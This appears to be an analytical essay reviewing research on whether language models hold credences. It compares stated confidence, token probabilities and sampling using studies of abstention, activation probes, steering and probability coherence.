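When formats disagree, the model might still have a single credence that each format measures with some error. For example, its credence in the answer "1869" might be 0.80, which stated confidence overstates and sampling understates. Or the model might have several internal quantities, with each format measuring a different one. Token probability could depend on the evidence for the answer, and stated confidence on how likely the model is to keep the answer when challenged. The model might also have no settled credence and produce a number only when prompted, based partly on the prompt's wording and scale.

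All three accounts predict that the formats will disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't favor any of them. They differ in other predictions:

| Account | The part of one format that another can't explain | The model's state before a prompt asks for its confidence | Probabilities of related claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One noisy credence | Is noise and predicts nothing else | Fixes the later reply, apart from noise | Coherent after correcting for noise and bias |
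| Several inner quantities | Predicts something else, such as a choice | Has parts that can change separately | No clear prediction |
| No settled credence | Depends on the prompt | Does little to fix the later reply | Often incoherent |

### Whether outputs can reveal a credence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers usually mean it literally when they call a model confident. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about what they believe. A well-calibrated number isn't enough for that, since a model could produce one by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that stated confidence, sampling or token probabilities reliably measure any credences models do have.

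Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because the software picks the number at random from several the model could have written, so whether the model reports its credence correctly is partly luck. This is a good reason not to treat a single reply as exact, but a noisy measurement is still evidence. They accept that many repeated reports might be informative. Digit weighting also avoids most of this noise.

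Sampling frequencies depend on the temperature and top-p, which the user sets, while a credence should depend only on the model. Keeling and Street think setting both to 1 solves this problem, but they still see no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's credence in it.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret because they belong to words, while credences belong to claims. Suppose a user asks "Did the Suez Canal open in 1869?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and unrelated words 0.08. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

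| Rule | Result | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | Ignores other words for yes |
| All words for yes | 0.70 | Yes and no together get only 0.80 |
| Words for yes, divided by words for yes and no | 0.875 | Ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim |

There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "Probably". In practice, a prompt that allows only two replies leaves little probability for other words. But the result can still change if the user rewords the question as "Is it true that the canal opened in 1869?", and none of the rules identifies the right wording.

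Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, avoid the need for such an inference by defining a model's credence in terms of its next-token probabilities. Their paper appeared a month before Keeling and Street's, so it isn't a direct reply. But a credence should also help predict the model's choices, and if another score predicts them better, there is less reason to call the token probability the model's belief.

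Another reply is that human beliefs have the same problems. A speaker in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) says that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent, and points to research on how the method of asking affects them. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfectly stable measure. It doesn't show that models have beliefs, because we also have other evidence that people have credences, including a long record of how they act. Experiments on models' choices and activations can supply similar evidence about models.

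### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Dharshan Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares how well two formats predict a model's choices. In phase 1, which never mentions abstaining, the model answers a question, and a separate call asks for its confidence in the answer. In phase 2, the model sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains.

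The main test used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without reasoning. Each answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA (facts) and MMLU-Pro (science and math), giving eight combinations of model and dataset. Each model stated its confidence as one of ten phrases and, separately, as a number from 0 to 100. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling fitted on other graded questions.

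For each score, Kumaran computed the AUROC for predicting abstention and subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness. A positive difference means that the score predicts abstention better than correctness.

| Score | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

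(The median for the number leaves out one combination in which over 98% of the replies were 100.)

The phase 2 prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. With a neutral prompt, the models abstained less, but the gap was still larger for the phrases than for token confidence in all eight combinations.

A simple threshold could also produce a gap like this. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.9 for half its answers and 0.6 for the rest, and abstains whenever its confidence is 0.6. Its stated confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and many at 0.6 are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than any in the study, even though this model's stated confidence is only an estimate of the probability that its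 answer is correct.

To test this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token confidence and kept the residual, the part the line didn't explain. Kumaran also did the reverse, to get the part of token confidence that stated confidence didn't explain. The table gives median AUROCs over the eight combinations, using the phrases.

| Residual | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
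| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right, its residual would be noise and would predict neither outcome. But the residual still predicted abstention, even after further controls for correctness and question difficulty. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit, that is unrelated to the truth.

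That conclusion depends on the noise in the stated confidence being separate from any noise in the decision. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for each of the model's answers to two questions, but an irrelevant feature makes the model treat one as 0.8 and the other as 0.6. If its threshold for committing to an answer is 0.7, it will state 0.8 and commit to the first, and state 0.6 and abstain on the second. The residuals of +0.1 and −0.1 then predict its choices perfectly but are unrelated to correctness, which is the pattern in the table.

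The stated confidence and the decision came from separate calls, so this error would have to be the same in both. For example, a name that sounds familiar could raise confidence in both calls. A persistent error like this could be part of a single mistaken credence that guides both the stated confidence and the decision. The residual analysis therefore shows that the two share something that token confidence lacks, but it doesn't show whether this is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

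The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The comparison with token confidence is weaker here because much of a reasoning model's uncertainty lies in which chain of thought it writes. Kumaran could compute token confidence in only seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence in four of them.

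### Probes and steering

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before the prompt had mentioned confidence or abstaining. One probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in activation space. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after that point.

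Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, can test whether such a state affects behavior. Kumaran computed a direction for stated confidence by subtracting the average activations for the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from the average for the 100 with the highest. Kumaran then removed the part this direction shared with a similar one for token confidence, and added the rest while Gemma 4 was deciding whether to commit to an answer. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time. Steering with the direction specific to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

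This is the most direct evidence for several inner quantities, because a part of stated confidence distinct from token confidence affected the model's choices. But the evidence comes from one model. In another, Gemma 3 27B, the two directions were so similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means identical) that Kumaran didn't try to separate them. One shared quantity could explain much of what both formats measure in Gemma.

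### How a model computes its stated confidence

Keeling and Street asked for a mechanism that connects a model's credence to its output. Kumaran and colleagues looked for one in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mostly using Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, in that order. The model then wrote its rating. It could work out its confidence at the colon, or work it out while reading the answer and retrieve it later.

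Several experiments favored early computation:

- Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of the network. Steering at the colon also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35). At the token after the line break, it had no effect.
- Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence answer did not.
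- Preventing the colon from using information directly from the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, preventing it from using the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for the control.

The model can't look ahead, so its computation at the line break could not depend on the later request for its confidence. The line break also had a special role in tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model. This is evidence against the idea that a model forms its confidence only when asked for it.

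The state at the line break also wasn't a summary of the token probabilities. Together, six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, far less than the activations did. Changing the activations at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating.

These experiments supply part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing, though for stated confidence rather than sampling. They show that the stated confidence comes from a state that exists before the model is asked for it, but they don't establish that this state is a credence. A readiness to commit, or a general impression of how well the answer fits the question, could have the same effects. The researchers also describe early computation as the main route rather than the only one, because restoring the activations at the line break only partly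 restored the original ratings.

### Whether decisions follow confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Token confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of which questions GPT-4o would skip than question difficulty or topic. In all four models, token confidence and stated confidence together predicted abstention better than either did alone. The two scores correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

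Steering Gemma 3 toward high or low confidence moved its abstention rate from 7.0% to 66.5%. The size of this effect is less impressive given how the researchers built the steering direction. They contrasted questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining, so steering along that direction would be expected to change how often the model abstains.

They also told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but when its token confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. If it had followed the instruction exactly and its credence had matched its token confidence, that threshold would have been 80%. The threshold had almost no effect on Gemma 3 until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the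 prompt and chose the one that worked best.

A probe on Gemma 3's activations just before it answered could predict both its token confidence and its stated confidence. The researchers conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal state. That fits the results, but activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe could also find two unrelated quantities in the same place. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, and in the trivia experiments, changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence.

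Models do worse when they have to work out the threshold from the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 0.91 for a penalty of 10, or 0.99 for a penalty of 100. But the models kept answering nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

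Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the stated number might differ from the model's real credence. That doesn't explain the result well, because answering as the models did with a penalty of 100 would be rational only with a credence of at least 0.99 in almost every answer. More likely, the models failed to turn the penalty into a rule for when to answer. The results therefore show that the models' credences had little effect on whether they answered, not that the models lacked credences.

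Applying the correct rule to the models' stated confidence would have improved their scores. The table gives averages on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Its own decisions | Rule applied to its stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |

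Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of these scores. Most of the improvement probably came from answering less often, so the improvement is weak evidence that the stated confidence contained information the models had not used.

The strongest models' choices fit a single credence in Smolin and Wilder's tests, where the prompts gave the threshold or the odds. A model may have a fairly stable credence and still act on it badly when it has to work out for itself what the stakes imply.

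### What incoherence reveals

Comparing a model's answers to related questions can show whether they could all come from one set of credences. The sure profit from a Dutch book against those answers measures how incoherent they are, and the pattern of errors may help explain what causes them.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

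P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

All four models' estimates violated these rules in the same way people's do. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra added term, like this one, were positive, and sums with two extra were about twice as large. Bigger models' estimates were more coherent, but none were perfectly so.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment in which a coherent probability θ lies behind each answer. The person, or language model, in effect draws N samples from θ and combines them with a prior that favors neither side. The average answer is

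(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 become average answers of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The underlying values satisfy the rule, since 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0, but the answers give 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10. The prior adds β/(N + 2β), here 0.10, to every answer, so each extra added term raises the sum by that amount.

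A model with a single coherent set of credences can therefore give incoherent answers. The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern when they asked each question five times.

However, neither pattern requires a coherent credence. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model that answered 0.5 to everything would also get positive sums, 0.5 with one extra term and 1 with two. Answers near 0 or 1 also have less room to vary. The results are consistent with one noisy credence, but also with a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers.

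In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) applied several established methods of estimating uncertainty to claims whose truth was undetermined. They concluded that the models of the time couldn't provide coherent probabilities.

The best recent models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one type of problem, the model is given a news source's track record and estimates the probability that a claim from that source is true. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to the claim being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The probability of the claim should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Each question was a separate call, so the model couldn't adjust one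 answer to fit another.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. If the gap between the direct and calculated answers varies around zero across the wordings, the model is unstable. If the gap always stays on one side of zero, the judgments contradict each other. The table gives gaps in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Noise from wording | Persistent gap |
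| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square over the reworded questions, so it can exceed the average gap. Its interval excluded zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's gap and leave most of Gemini's.

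The persistent gaps differed from problem to problem instead of sharing one direction, but a single bias toward the middle can produce that pattern. With the Bayesian Sampler's numbers from above, the direct answer in the news example would be 0.756 and the calculated one 0.737. If the source were equally likely to be careful or careless, both would be 0.66. So even Potash's results don't rule out one set of coherent credences behind the answers.

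GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could have been coherent without having settled credences beforehand, because the evidence was in the prompt and a model that calculated each answer correctly from scratch would also be coherent. When the prompt gave all the numbers, every model's average gap was close to zero on the simpler types of problem, but DeepSeek still had a persistent gap of 0.36 once the more complex problems were included. Coherence among answers about the model's own knowledge, such as the date the canal opened, would be better evidence of a stored credence.

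### How well each account fits

The part of stated confidence that token confidence couldn't explain predicted the models' choices, and in Gemma 4 it had its own effect on them. This fits poorly with the simplest one-credence account, in which every format is a noisy measure of the same thing. It fits better with a modified account, in which one credence shapes both a model's stated confidence and its choices, while token probability mainly measures the evidence for the answer. Smolin and Wilder's results fit the modified account too, since they inferred a single credence from stated probabilities, decisions and bets.

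The hypothesis that the model has several inner quantities best fits the experiments on Gemma 4, and it explains why both scores helped to predict abstention. But it isn't clear that readiness to commit is different from belief, since standing by an answer is much of what we expect from someone who believes it. An experiment could separate the two by rewarding a model for committing to answers it thinks are wrong. Larger rewards should make the model readier to commit without changing how strongly it believes the answer is right.

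The strong form of the idea that models have no settled credence is wrong, at least for the models in the trivia experiments, because their confidence was largely in place before they were asked for it. A weaker form may still be true, because the confidence formed as the model read the answer, and nothing shows that it had a credence in "1869" before the question came up. The wording effects Potash measured and the sensitivity of scores to the surrounding text also suggest that some of what a model reports depends on the prompt.

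### Predicting correctness and measuring belief

Even if a model has a credence, a better estimate of correctness need not be a better estimate of that credence. Kumaran used logistic regressions on the same three scores (phrase, number and token confidence) to predict whether an answer was correct and whether the model abstained. For correctness, token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the scores explained, while the two kinds of stated confidence added little of their own (a median of 2%). For abstention, the stronger kind of stated confidence alone accounted for a median of 34% and token confidence alone for 11%, with much of the rest shared between scores. A user who wants to know whether an answer is right should therefore weight the scores differently from one who wants to know what the model will do.

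Recalibration makes the difference larger. Suppose a model would risk up to $19 to win $1 if "1869" is right, as it would with a credence of 0.95. The fitted weights from the earlier example give 0.75, because graded answers with similar scores were right about 75% of the time. The 0.75 estimate is better for deciding whether to trust the date, but worse for predicting how the model will bet. If the model could risk $6 to win $1, a bet that has a positive expected return only when the chance of being right is above 0.86, we would predict from 0.75 that it would decline, when it would in fact accept.

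The grades added information about the model's mistakes that the model itself may lack. A combination that corrects the model's overconfidence can therefore move further from the model's credence as it gets closer to the truth.

To measure belief, one would fit the weights to the model's choices instead of grades, then test them on another kind of choice. These choices could be bets, decisions to abstain, or, as in Pawitan and Holmes's *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. If weights fitted to bets also predicted when a model abstains or changes its answer, that would be better evidence of a credence than any improvement in Brier score.
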